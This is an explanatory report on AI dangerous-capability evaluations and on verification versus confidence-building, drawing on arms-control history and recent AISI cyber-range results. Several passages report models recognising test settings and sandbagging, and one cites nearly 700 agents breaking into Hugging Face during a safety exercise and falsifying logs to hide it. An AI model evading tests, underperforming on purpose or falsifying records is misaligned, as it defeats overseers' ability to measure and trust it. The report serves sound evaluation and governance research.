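# Verification and confidence-building in AI evaluations: showing that a dangerous capability is present or absent

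## Why a capability is easier to show than to rule out

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI system can do something that could contribute to severe harm, such as attacking a computer network unaided or helping a novice make a biological weapon. AI companies run these tests on their own models, usually before release. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and a few independent organisations also run them. The results inform decisions about release and safeguards. Companies also use them as evidence when they tell a regulator, a customer or a foreign government that a model cannot do some dangerous thing, and the listener has to judge how far to believe the claim.

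Claims that a model lacks a capability are harder to support than claims that it has one, and would be even if every company were honest. This is the first difficulty for anyone trying to verify a claim of inability, which means judging it on evidence that the company does not control.

### What a test looks like

The AI models discussed here are very large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Two checkpoints of one model can differ in what they can do, so a test result applies directly only to the checkpoint tested, and applying it to a later one is an inference. People usually use a model through software that gives it an instruction (the prompt) and may also let it run programs, search the web or keep files. Evaluators call this software scaffolding.

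A common test of hacking skill is the capture-the-flag task. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, AISI's 2024 account of its methods, describes the task as one of the institute's main formats. The tester hides a piece of text, the flag, in a target system and instructs the model to find it. The model writes a command, the scaffolding runs it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model produces the flag or the budget runs out. A program then compares the model's answer with the flag.

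If the model returns the flag, it can break into that system, and no later failure will change that. If it doesn't, the tester knows only that one checkpoint, with one prompt, one set of tools and one budget, did not find the flag on one attempt.

### One success against any number of failures

A model can do X if it does X under at least one set of conditions, and it cannot do X only if it fails under every set. The conditions include the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts, the amount of computation and any further training. One valid success is therefore enough to show that a model has a capability, but a finite list of failures can't rule the capability out, because some conditions always remain untried. Even with only ten options for each of those five conditions, a tester would face 100,000 combinations, and nobody can list all the possible prompts.

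Grey and Segerie (2025), in *Safety by Measurement*, a review of evaluation methods, count this asymmetry among the fundamental limits of the field. CeSIA's *Limitations*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, gives examples. OpenAI's GPT-4 at first appeared unable to play the video game Minecraft, but it could play once the Voyager project built scaffolding around it in 2023. The researchers could only send queries and read the answers, so the model's weights had not changed. Google's Gemini translated sentences from Kalamang, a language with about a hundred speakers in Papua New Guinea, after researchers put a grammar book and a dictionary into its prompt. A tester who left out the books would presumably have recorded a failure. The chapter also cites research in which even trivial changes to the format of the worked examples in a prompt moved performance by up to 76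 percent.

The set of conditions also grows after the test. AISI noted in 2024 that outsiders may publish new agent software, or new ways of drawing out what a model can do, after the model's release. A company's claim that its model lacks a capability therefore has to cover tools that don't exist when the company makes the claim.

The best performance a tester has drawn out of a model is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. Researchers are not always careful about this. Grey and Segerie write that dangerous-capability evaluations establish upper bounds, but also that evaluations cannot prove a capability is absent. The two statements are consistent only if "upper bound" means the best result so far.

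A recent case shows both sides of the asymmetry. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports results on the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network on which models practise attacks. Zero Energy has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The goal was to recover the stored, scrambled form of an administrator's password in the research part of the network. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

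The first solved run was enough to show that GPT-6.2 Astra can do this, and the other eleven are evidence of how reliably it does it. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI still called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". A test that a model passes every time cannot show the limit of the model's ability. The range had taken five months to design, build and secure, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

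A success has to be valid, and it demonstrates the capability only under the conditions of the test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a router configuration error that let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The runs therefore show that the models can take over this network from a foothold inside it, but not whether they could have gained that foothold themselves. The simulated network also had no human defenders. Other successes turn out to be invalid because the model had seen the answer in training or had found a loophole in the scoring. Testers can often trace such faults in their records because the dispute is about particular runs, whereas a claim of inability has no such run to examine.

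### No evidence, evidence of absence, proof of absence

People use "we found no dangerous capability" for three quite different situations, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

The weakest claim that a capability is absent is that a tester looked for it, perhaps briefly, and found no evidence of it. This describes only the search, so it can be true even of a model that would have succeeded on the next prompt.

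Evidence of absence is stronger because it comes from a search that would probably have found the capability if the model had it, but did not. The strength of this evidence depends on the detection probability, the chance that a check finds the capability if it is there. A model's failure on a test should shift a reader's belief a good deal if the test would catch nine in ten capable models, but hardly at all if it would catch only one in ten (see "Calculating what a negative result rules out" for the arithmetic). The tester has to argue for the detection probability, because a list of failed attempts does not include it.

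To prove that a model lacks a capability, evaluators would have to show that no prompt, tool, number of attempts or later modification could bring it out. Testing cannot show this for a general-purpose model. It can prove narrower claims, such as that a given checkpoint failed a given set of 200 questions in one test, but safety decisions depend on what the model can do beyond those questions.

Evidence of absence is thus the realistic aim, and it can be stronger or weaker. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy are an example of moderate evidence. Other models solved the same range in every completed run, so an impossible task or broken equipment cannot explain the failures. But AISI pointed out that better scaffolding, bigger budgets or a human steering the model could all improve results, and it did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The failures are therefore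 decent evidence that Sol could not solve this range alone under roughly these conditions, but much weaker evidence that a skilled attacker using Sol could not. The second claim may be the one a government cares about.

Ruling out a capability means concluding, with a stated level of confidence, that it falls below a threshold, the level, set in advance, at which stronger safeguards become necessary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies had not shown that the models could do this, but their evidence that the models could not had become too weak to justify releasing them without added safeguards.

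### What a system can do and what it tends to do

Evaluators also measure propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally distinguishes what a system can do (its capability) from what it tends to do (its propensity). A model may be able to write a convincing lie but almost never write one. Capability and propensity both affect risk. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats propensities as what to assess when judging how likely a dangerous capability is to cause harm.

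Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference into mathematics. For capability they take a standard formula from educational testing:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the chance of success changes around that difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half, and more ability never lowers it. A propensity is different because too much of it can be as bad as too little. The paper therefore multiplies a rising curve of this kind by a falling one, which gives a hill-shaped curve where success is likely only when the propensity is within a certain range. In the paper's example, a system chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the $30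 option is best. A reckless system picks the $500 option and a timid one picks the certain $10, so both answer wrongly even though they may be able to calculate the averages.

In experiments on six families of language models, capability and propensity together predicted performance better than either alone. The propensities were mild, such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue, so the result supports distinguishing the two but reveals little about dangerous behaviour.

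A model can fail a test for a dangerous capability because it lacks the capability or because it doesn't use it. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues note that a system with great skill in communication but little tendency to manipulate may do badly at persuasion tasks. Refusal is a more common example. A model trained to decline hacking requests will fail a capture-the-flag task, and the tester won't learn whether it could have found the flag. A refusal also doesn't show what the model will do later. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 Anthropic paper, which argues that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may miss how a model responds as a conversation develops. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for Zero Energy, so those results reflect ability. Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is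 a harder version of the same problem and is discussed in "Testing hard enough for a failure to mean something."

It is also hard to show that a model lacks a propensity. One bad act shows that a model can misbehave, but a propensity concerns how often it does so and in which situations. OpenAI wrote in December 2026 that it wants to know how models behave across "far more situations than we can ever test", in a post that RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) reproduces. The following sections are about capability and discuss propensity only where it hides a capability from the tester.

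### How evaluators describe their own limits

In 2024, after about a year of testing, AISI wrote that the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. It said that how fully evaluations can draw out a model's capabilities was an open question, and that it was still far from being able to claim its own efforts came close to what a well-motivated actor might achieve. It cautioned that performance varied greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one did not justify a conclusion about the rest, and that automated tests alone did not support strong claims. It also warned that testers who tune prompts on the same tasks they later use as the test will overstate what the model can do.

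The institute and the field were both new then, and models have changed a great deal since, but evaluators are still modest about what their tests can show. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, written after six AI companies signed voluntary safety pledges that President Trump unveiled, quoted several of them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, said it was very hard to get results that are informative outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said evaluations were becoming less accurate as evaluators moved from single models to systems of several interacting agents, because each step adds sources of variation. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, disclosed that it had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before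 release, while the voluntary standard it follows says an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty.

In 2024 AISI mentioned a concern that AI systems might one day be manipulated to fail particular tests. By early 2026 Bengio and colleagues were reporting that models had more often begun to distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, went further in a statement quoted by NPR, writing that evaluators are losing the ability to test models in contexts that the models take to be unobserved. If he is right, many existing tests are becoming less likely to detect a dangerous capability, and a clean result from one of them is weaker evidence of absence than it was a year earlier.

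None of these people concludes that testing is pointless. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, another research nonprofit, told NPR that evaluation results remain among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models. Mallen thought there was "pretty strong evidence" that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. He was describing the absence of a propensity rather than a capability, and he claimed no more than testing can support.

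## Choosing between verification and confidence-building

Most of the evaluators quoted above were talking about tests they had run themselves. A government, customer or rival company usually hears about a test from whoever ran it, and has to decide how much to trust the report. That depends partly on the arrangements between the two sides. Verification is the arms-control term for arrangements meant to catch false claims. Confidence-building measures are meant to reduce suspicion and misunderstanding between parties who may both be honest.

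*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) defines verification as any process by which states can assess each other's compliance with an agreement. It calls the state that has to show compliance the Prover and the state that checks the Verifier. Satellite photography and spying are unilateral because the Verifier needs no help from the Prover, whereas an inspection needs both sides to take part. The definition includes even reading the Prover's own statement and finding it plausible. The narrower sense introduced earlier, judging a specific claim or commitment on evidence that the checked party does not control, is more useful for claims about AI models.

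*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes confidence-building measures as actions that reduce hostility, prevent escalation and improve trust, such as telephone hotlines for nuclear crises and invitations to watch military exercises. Verification and confidence-building overlap in practice, and the paper lists "observation and verification" as one of four categories of confidence-building. For this report, they differ mainly in that verification is designed with a determined cheater in mind. A hotline can help when two governments are about to misread each other, but it doesn't protect either of them from deliberate lies.

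### From Helsinki to Vienna

European states worked through this difference over about fifteen years, starting with measures that nobody could check. In 1975 the 35 members of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed *The Helsinki Final Act* (CSCE, 1975). They agreed to notify each other at least 21 days before manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops, and to state each manoeuvre's purpose, area and dates and the size of the forces involved. They said they were worried about "misunderstanding or miscalculation" by governments that lacked clear and timely information. Notification and invitations to observers were both voluntary, and the inviting state decided how many observers could come and on what conditions. States with territory outside Europe, such as the Soviet Union, needed to report only manoeuvres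 within 250 kilometres of their European frontiers.

None of this could expose a government that was hiding something. If no notice arrives, the other side can't tell whether there is no exercise or a secret one. But a notice can calm a neighbour that has other sources. If the neighbour's satellites spot 30,000 troops moving, and a notice with matching details arrived three weeks earlier, the neighbour has less reason to fear an attack.

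The NATO countries wanted more, and in January 1984, a week after a new conference opened in Stockholm, they proposed on-site inspection, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference*. The delegations spent most of the next eighteen months arguing over whether confidence-building should consist of declarations, as the Soviet Union and its allies preferred, or of concrete measures. A substantial deal looked possible only in late summer 1986, when the Soviet government indicated that it could accept inspectors. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reported that the Soviet Union had never before given a foreign power an automatic right to inspect conventional forces deep inside its territory.

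Under the *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (CSCE, 1986), states had to give 42 days' notice of activities involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. They also agreed to separate visits by observers and inspectors.

The host had to invite up to two observers from every other state whenever an exercise reached a higher threshold, which the U.S. Department of State gives as 17,000 troops. The host wrote the programme, provided the map and transport, gave the daily briefings and guided the observers, who had to follow its instructions. Observers could bring their own binoculars if the host examined and approved them, but they could not enter restricted sites.

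Under the CSCE rules of 1986, a state that doubted another's compliance could request an inspection. It chose the area and had to give its reasons, but a dispute over those reasons could not delay the visit. The host had to reply within 24 hours and admit the team within 36 hours of the request, which left little time to disperse thousands of troops. Up to four inspectors had 48 hours, on the ground or in the air, with their own maps, cameras, binoculars and dictaphones. A country had to accept only three inspections a year, and only one from the same state. Host officials accompanied the inspectors, and sensitive sites, warships, military vehicles and aircraft were off limits. A team could therefore find out whether a large unannounced exercise was under way in the area it had picked, but not what was inside a particular bunker.

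*Accord at Stockholm*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, judged that the Stockholm agreement reduced the "remote but still significant" risk of a surprise attack, because no state could mass forces without prompt inspection.

The next step was to check a written declaration. States first adopted the Vienna Document in 1990 and last updated it in 2011, according to *What are military facility visits?* by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), the CSCE's successor. Each of the OSCE's 57 members reports its forces and major weapons every year. Under the document's 1999 edition, other states may make an evaluation visit to a reported unit to see whether it matches the report (reproduced in CVCE, 2005, an online archive of European history). A team of up to three people gives five to seven days' notice and has at most 12 hours on one working day. A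 state must accept one such visit a year for every sixty units it has reported, up to fifteen visits. It may declare units unavailable up to five times a year, for 30 days in total.

Those quotas largely determine what visitors can detect. Suppose a state reports 600 units and so must accept ten visits, and that the visitors pick units at random and always notice a false entry. If one entry is false, they have a 10 in 600 chance of finding it, or under 2 percent. If 60 are false, they have about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one. The visits are therefore a decent check against wholesale falsification but a very weak one against a single false entry. They also cover only the units that the state has listed. "Checking for undeclared models and sites" discusses unlisted units.

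States used these rights often, averaging 90 inspections and 45 evaluation visits a year between 1992 and 2012, according to the Wikipedia article *Vienna Document*. But the commitments are political rather than legal, and they failed before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* recounts that many states tried to use the document during Russia's military build-up near Ukraine in April 2021, and again that December. The Wikipedia article adds that Ukraine formally asked for an explanation in April 2021, and that Russian authorities did not attend a meeting Ukraine requested.

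Russia's invasion is weak evidence against confidence-building measures, because no notification or inspection can stop a government that has decided to attack. The measures may even have helped a little, since Russia had agreed to answer requests for clarification and other governments could see that it had not done so. Still, the precedent is discouraging for anyone hoping to learn what a hostile party is planning.

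### Declarations that nobody checks

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no verification regime. Its members instead agreed to exchange yearly declarations about their biological activities, which they call confidence-building measures (CBMs), but nobody visits to check whether the declarations are right. *How to submit*, from the BWC Implementation Support Unit, the small United Nations office that serves the convention, sets a deadline of 15 April for declarations covering the previous calendar year. The office encourages states to file late rather than not at all. According to the unit's *CBM Report Submissions*, the public can read a declaration only if the state that sent it consents.

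Participation is improving. CBW Events (2025), which reports on the convention's meetings, counted 106 returns in 2023, the first year above a hundred, and 113 in 2024. It suggested that states may be reluctant to take part because they are unsure what the system achieves. *BWC confidence building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, calls the declarations a promising tool but cites low participation, doubts about whether the returns are complete and accurate, too little analysis of them, and restricted access to many of them.

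Even if every member filed on time, readers would still have no way within the system to tell a true statement from a false one. The declarations do have some value as a record. If a government later obtains evidence of a secret laboratory, which would have to come from outside the system, it can compare that evidence with what the other state declared, and a false return is harder to explain away than a missing one.

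### Five questions

The European and biological cases suggest five questions to ask about any measure. The more the answers point to the checker, the closer the measure is to verification.

1. Is there a specific commitment or claim?
2. Who chooses what the checker sees?
3. Can the checker take independent measurements?
4. If somebody is cheating, how likely is the check to catch them?
5. What follows a finding?

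Verification requires a specific claim, such as that a given checkpoint, with given tools and a given budget, can't take over a certain kind of network. A tester who watches the model take over such a network under those conditions has shown the claim to be false. No test could contradict a company's general declaration that it is committed to safety.

A host who chooses what inspectors see can show them only harmless things. In an AI evaluation, the choices include the checkpoint, the tasks, the tools, the length of the test, and whether the model's refusals are switched off. A company could let outsiders pick every task and still mislead them by handing over a weaker checkpoint. Independent measurement also matters, because testers who run the model themselves and keep their own logs have better evidence than testers who receive a spreadsheet of results, even if both groups chose the tasks.

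The questions about choice and measurement are meant to help estimate the chance of catching a cheater. That chance is the hardest thing to estimate, and people seldom try. How high it needs to be depends on what happens to a company that is caught. A one-in-ten chance of exposure may deter a company that would lose its licence, but probably won't deter one that would only have to issue a correction.

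| Measure | Specific claim? | Who chooses what is seen? | Independent measurements? | Chance of catching a cheater | After a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification, Helsinki | Yes, but voluntary | The sender | None | None from the notice alone | No set procedure |
| Invited observers, Stockholm | Yes, the notification | Mostly the host | Few, with equipment the host approves | Low | Left to the observers' governments |
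| Inspection, Stockholm | Yes | The inspecting state, outside restricted sites | Yes | Good for a large exercise in the chosen area | Report to all members |
| Evaluation visit, Vienna | Yes, the yearly report | The visitors choose the unit | Yes, within limits | Low for one false entry, fair for many | Report to all members |
| Biological declaration | Yes, the return | The declaring state | None | None from the return alone | Little analysis |

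An observer and an inspector may watch the same tanks, but the inspector's report is stronger evidence because the host did not choose the place and had about 36 hours to prepare. A host expecting observers has known about its own exercise for months. Embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI company with continuing access, could be closer to observers or to inspectors, depending on the terms of their access (see "What visitors, inspectors and embedded evaluators can check").

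### A verification score

Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, tried to put numbers on the same scale. They worked with data from the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University, at a two-day research event in April 2026, and scored 31 arms-control agreements from 0 to 100. The score combines six variables:

- the number of verification mechanisms
- the depth of access that inspectors get
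- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
- how automatically an inspection starts, or whether the host can delay or refuse it
- provisions for national technical means, such as a state's own satellites
- how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover

The number of mechanisms and the depth of access each have a weight of 2.0, while automatic triggers and phase coverage each have a weight of 1.5. The other two factors have lower weights because the researchers regard them as supporting architecture rather than direct checks on weapons. An online tool lets users change the weights and see how the ranking changes.

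START I, the 1991 nuclear treaty between Washington and Moscow, scored highest at 58.69, followed by its successor New START at 56.84. The Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly observation aircraft over each other's territory, scored 36.47, and the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored an average of 13.97 points more than those on low-risk weapons, but there were many exceptions, which Wan and colleagues attribute to politics. The United States and the Soviet Union had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks from each other, whereas agreements among many states tend to have weaker verification even for equally dangerous weapons.

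The top of the ranking is plausible, but the bottom is odd. The Antarctic Treaty scores 17.35, slightly less than the Biological Weapons Convention, although the treaty lets its main members inspect any station on the continent at any time and the convention has no inspectors. A method that partly counts mechanisms on paper can produce results like this. The six variables cover choice, access and measurement fairly well, but none of them estimates how likely a cheater is to be caught, or what happens next. The researchers also argue that access and automatic triggers matter most under the conditions that lead to cheating. That may be right, but it can't be tested with these data, which cover treaty provisions and not whether anybody cheated.

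According to the paper, reporting duties and triggered checks are likely to transfer to AI more easily than deep access to systems and training data, which would be harder to carry out and justify. If so, early AI agreements will be closer to confidence-building than to verification.

### Where AI measures fall

Most existing proposals are for confidence-building. In 2023 OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held a workshop on confidence-building for AI. Shoker and colleagues report that participants settled on hotlines, incident sharing, system cards and similar documents, markers showing where content came from, joint red-teaming (organised attempts to bring out a model's dangerous abilities), table-top crisis exercises, and the sharing of datasets and evaluations. The participants saw limits to nearly all of these measures. For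 incident sharing, they could not say which events should count as incidents or how to ensure that reports were accurate.

A system card is a document in which a company describes a model's intended uses, limitations and test results. It makes specific claims, which is more than a dialogue offers. But the company can choose the tests, run them and write up the results, and outsiders often have no access to the version it tested. Shoker and colleagues note that system cards often describe the base model, while the public gets a version with further safety training, so outsiders struggle to reproduce the findings. The problem is worse between rival states, since each has reasons to exaggerate or understate what its models can do. A system card on its own therefore resembles a biological declaration, but it becomes more like a Vienna Document report when outsiders gain a right to rerun the tests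 on the same checkpoint.

Watermarks, which are hidden patterns in a model's output, allow a kind of measurement, because a recipient with the right detector can look for the pattern. This tests only whether a particular system made a particular picture, and the result is not conclusive either way. Some image watermarks disappear under ordinary JPEG compression, and a forger can add one to a genuine photograph.

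Joint testing ranges from observation, where one company watches another run a demonstration it has prepared, to something closer to inspection, where an outside team brings its own tasks and runs the model itself. In the second case, the company wants to protect its weights, and the tester may need to keep the questions secret. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) gives two reasons for this secrecy. A test of knowledge about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a company that knows the questions can train its model to pass.

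Harack describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, AISI and Anthropic inspected a piece of code together, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation without revealing that data to each other. Such demonstrations rely on hardware for secret computation, such as confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips that shields data while the chip works on it. Harack thinks AI companies and government institutes could use the approach at scale today. He is more cautious about rival states, because the makers of confidential computing did not design it to withstand a determined attack by a great power. The method can show only that the agreed test ran on the agreed data, not that the test was hard enough to bring out a dangerous capability.

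The most prominent measure between governments is the AI channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026, at the end of a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), the White House fact sheet commits the two countries to a dialogue on risks and benefits and a bilateral channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the American text and the Chinese government's, which are almost the same. The main difference is that the American version uses President Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence", where the Chinese one uses "AI".

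Two months later, there were still few details. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency, quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in November that the channel should let either side warn the other promptly about serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described the next talks as upcoming. Public statements had not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

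In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology-policy consultant Paul Triolo suggested that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely reason to send a warning through the channel. Both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

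By the five questions, this arrangement is almost entirely confidence-building. The two governments have promised to talk and have made no claim about any model that a test could refute. The side that sends a warning decides what goes into it, and the announcements mention no right to inspect. The receiving side might notice an incident itself if its own computers were the target, but it would have little chance of learning about one that stayed inside the other country. Even an honest warning could be wrong if the government sending it relied on falsified logs. VOA mentions a case in which nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it. Exchanging best practices would help each side test its own models and understand the other's results, but it would not let either side test the other's models.

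The White House Accord, from the same month, is an arrangement between companies and their own government. Six AI companies signed its safety pledges. The pledges are voluntary, so outsiders have no legal right under the accord to demand a check, and the consequences of a bad finding depend largely on the companies and on public pressure. Testers can get far less access under voluntary standards than they ask for, as SecureBio's four days with Astra showed. The pledges would come closer to verification if outside evaluators chose the checkpoints and tasks, ran the tests themselves, and could publish what they found without the company's approval.

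### When confidence-building is enough

The best argument for confidence-building is that it can start now. Harack and colleagues think states could already verify agreements to share knowledge about AI risks, within political limits. States cannot yet verify agreements to regulate computation in data centres, and making that possible would take several years of serious work on hardware and institutions. Confidence-building measures, by contrast, are quick to negotiate and easy to change or drop, and Shoker and colleagues argue that they can start small and grow into formal rules.

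Helsinki seems to support this, because voluntary notices in 1975 led within eleven years to inspections that a host could not refuse, though the notices were not the only cause. The U.S. Department of State credits the 1985 summit between President Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev with giving the talks political impetus, and the breakthrough came when the Soviet government changed its position. The biological declarations show that confidence-building does not always lead to verification. The UN's table of returns goes back to 1987, but the convention still has no verification regime. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that members were still examining ways to strengthen the convention in August 2026.

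Confidence-building can also prevent misunderstandings that verification would be too slow to correct. Shoker and colleagues recall that in 1988 an American warship shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard, after its radar system wrongly identified the airliner as a military aircraft. An AI agent that escaped from a company and broke into a foreign ministry might likewise look like a deliberate attack. The ministry would need an explanation within hours, so inspecting the company's records a month later would not help. A communication channel could provide that explanation if the other side answers, but in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a call from the American defence secretary.

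The main danger is that people take confidence-building for proof. Even specialists can make this mistake. Shoker and colleagues list the Biological Weapons Convention among treaties with third-party verification, which it lacks. A statement that outside experts examined a model is even easier to misread. The experts may have spent a month testing the model with their own tasks or an afternoon watching a demonstration, and a customer who hears only the statement is likely to assume the more thorough examination.

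A party can exploit that confusion by making a show of openness. A government gives up little by inviting observers if it controls what they see, and a company can publish a long system card while refusing anyone the access needed to repeat its tests. Such gestures may also reduce the pressure to accept real checks, as the declarations the Soviet Union preferred in Stockholm would have done. The NATO countries held out for inspection for two and a half years and got it, so accepting an easier measure first is not always the quickest way to get a harder one.

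States and companies guard their secrets, so demanding full access for verification can end a negotiation that proposing a hotline would not. The right choice depends on what the parties fear. If they fear a misunderstanding, they should set up notifications and a communication channel without waiting for better technology. Anyone who plans to release a model or drop a safeguard because the model supposedly lacks a dangerous capability needs evidence that the company making the claim does not control. If the company can't yet provide such evidence, it should at least publish who chose the checkpoint and the tasks, who ran the model, and whether the testers were free to report what they found.

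## Stating the capability and showing that it is present

Verification needs a claim that specifies in advance what the model would have to do, for whom, with what help and how often. "This model is not dangerous" is not specific enough to test because it doesn't identify what the model would have to do to disprove it.

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) suggests asking what somebody is claiming about a model, what they tested, and whether the two match. Its main example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. A high score supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Some developers have used it to claim graduate-level scientific reasoning, which the test doesn't support. Claims of inability can overreach in the same way, as when a developer concludes that a model can't hack because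 it failed a few hacking puzzles.

### From a vague claim to a testable one

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, would make the claim that a model "poses no serious cyber risk" more specific by first naming an attacker, a method and a target. In one of their examples, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. They would count the model's help as significant only if it raised the non-expert's performance to that of a cybersecurity apprentice, the next tier of attacker.

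The tester still has to make several choices, each of which can change the result. The example below targets a company network because testers have a simulated one. The budget is in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

| Element | Choice in the example | Risk of leaving it open |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One named checkpoint, with its refusals switched off | The company tests a weaker version |
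| Actor | A person with no security training, who supplies only the opening instruction | An expert could steer the model past the point where it gets stuck |
| Task | Take over a simulated company network in 32 steps, from a foothold inside it | People disagree over whether a partial break-in counts |
| Tools | A standard agent program with a command line | Better software turns failures into successes |
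| Budget | 100 million tokens per attempt | The test stops before the model would have succeeded |
| Success rate | The share of attempts that end in full takeover | One lucky or unlucky run decides the result |
| Threshold | One attempt in twenty | The company decides afterwards what is acceptable |

The claim is now that a person with no security training, using this checkpoint with these tools and this budget, will take over this network in fewer than one attempt in twenty. A test can contradict this claim. Three takeovers in ten attempts would be strong evidence against it, because three or more would happen only about 1 percent of the time if the true rate were one in twenty. Ten failures would be much weaker evidence for it, because a model with a success rate of exactly one in twenty would fail all ten attempts about 60 percent of the time.

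The threshold in this example is invented, and a real one would need a justification. An attacker who makes ten independent attempts, each with a one in twenty chance of success, will succeed at least once about 40 percent of the time. One in twenty may therefore be too lenient if attackers can retry easily without anyone noticing.

The claim is also narrow. It doesn't cover fraudulent emails, expert attackers or guarded networks, so a developer would need several such claims. Goemans and colleagues recommend starting with the routes to harm that demand the least skill, because a model that can't help with these is unlikely to help with anything harder. This is sensible, but a model might fail on the easy routes and still help with a harder one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that AI models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily complete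 others that people find hard.

The same AISI post contains a good example of a fully specified claim. The institute estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, run in the institute's test set-up with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80 percent of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in the test. Readers can easily overlook that last condition, but without it the estimate would be a claim about hacking in general.

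Naming the checkpoint also matters. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, some people argued in 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They relied on tests of an early internal checkpoint, and they were roughly right about that checkpoint, but the version Anthropic released to selected partners in April was much stronger.

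### Proxy tasks and precursors

Testers can't let a model attack a real power station, so they use proxy tasks, which are safe tasks whose results should predict performance on the dangerous one. For their non-expert attacker, Goemans and colleagues propose two sets of capture-the-flag tasks, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them. To set the pass mark, the tester would ideally have people at each skill level try the tasks with only internet search to help them. The apprentices' scores would define apprentice-level performance. However, the volunteers may not try as hard as real attackers, and a developer in a hurry to release may prefer tasks on which its model performs badly.

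A good proxy task for showing that a capability is absent differs from a good one for showing that it is present. Someone who can't swim one length of a pool can't swim the English Channel, but most people who can swim a length probably can't either, so passing the pool test is little evidence that someone could swim the Channel. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, make the corresponding point about AI that failing a proxy task shows safety only if every way of carrying out the dangerous act requires the ability to do that task.

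Precursor capabilities are easier abilities that developers expect to appear before a dangerous one. Developers use them to forecast what later models will be able to do. A developer identifies the abilities a model would need first, designs proxy tasks for them, and stops to add precautions once a model succeeds. Partial progress on a long task can also serve as a precursor. On the 32-step network in the example above, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps but never finished, so anyone tracking that average had some warning before Mythos Preview finished.

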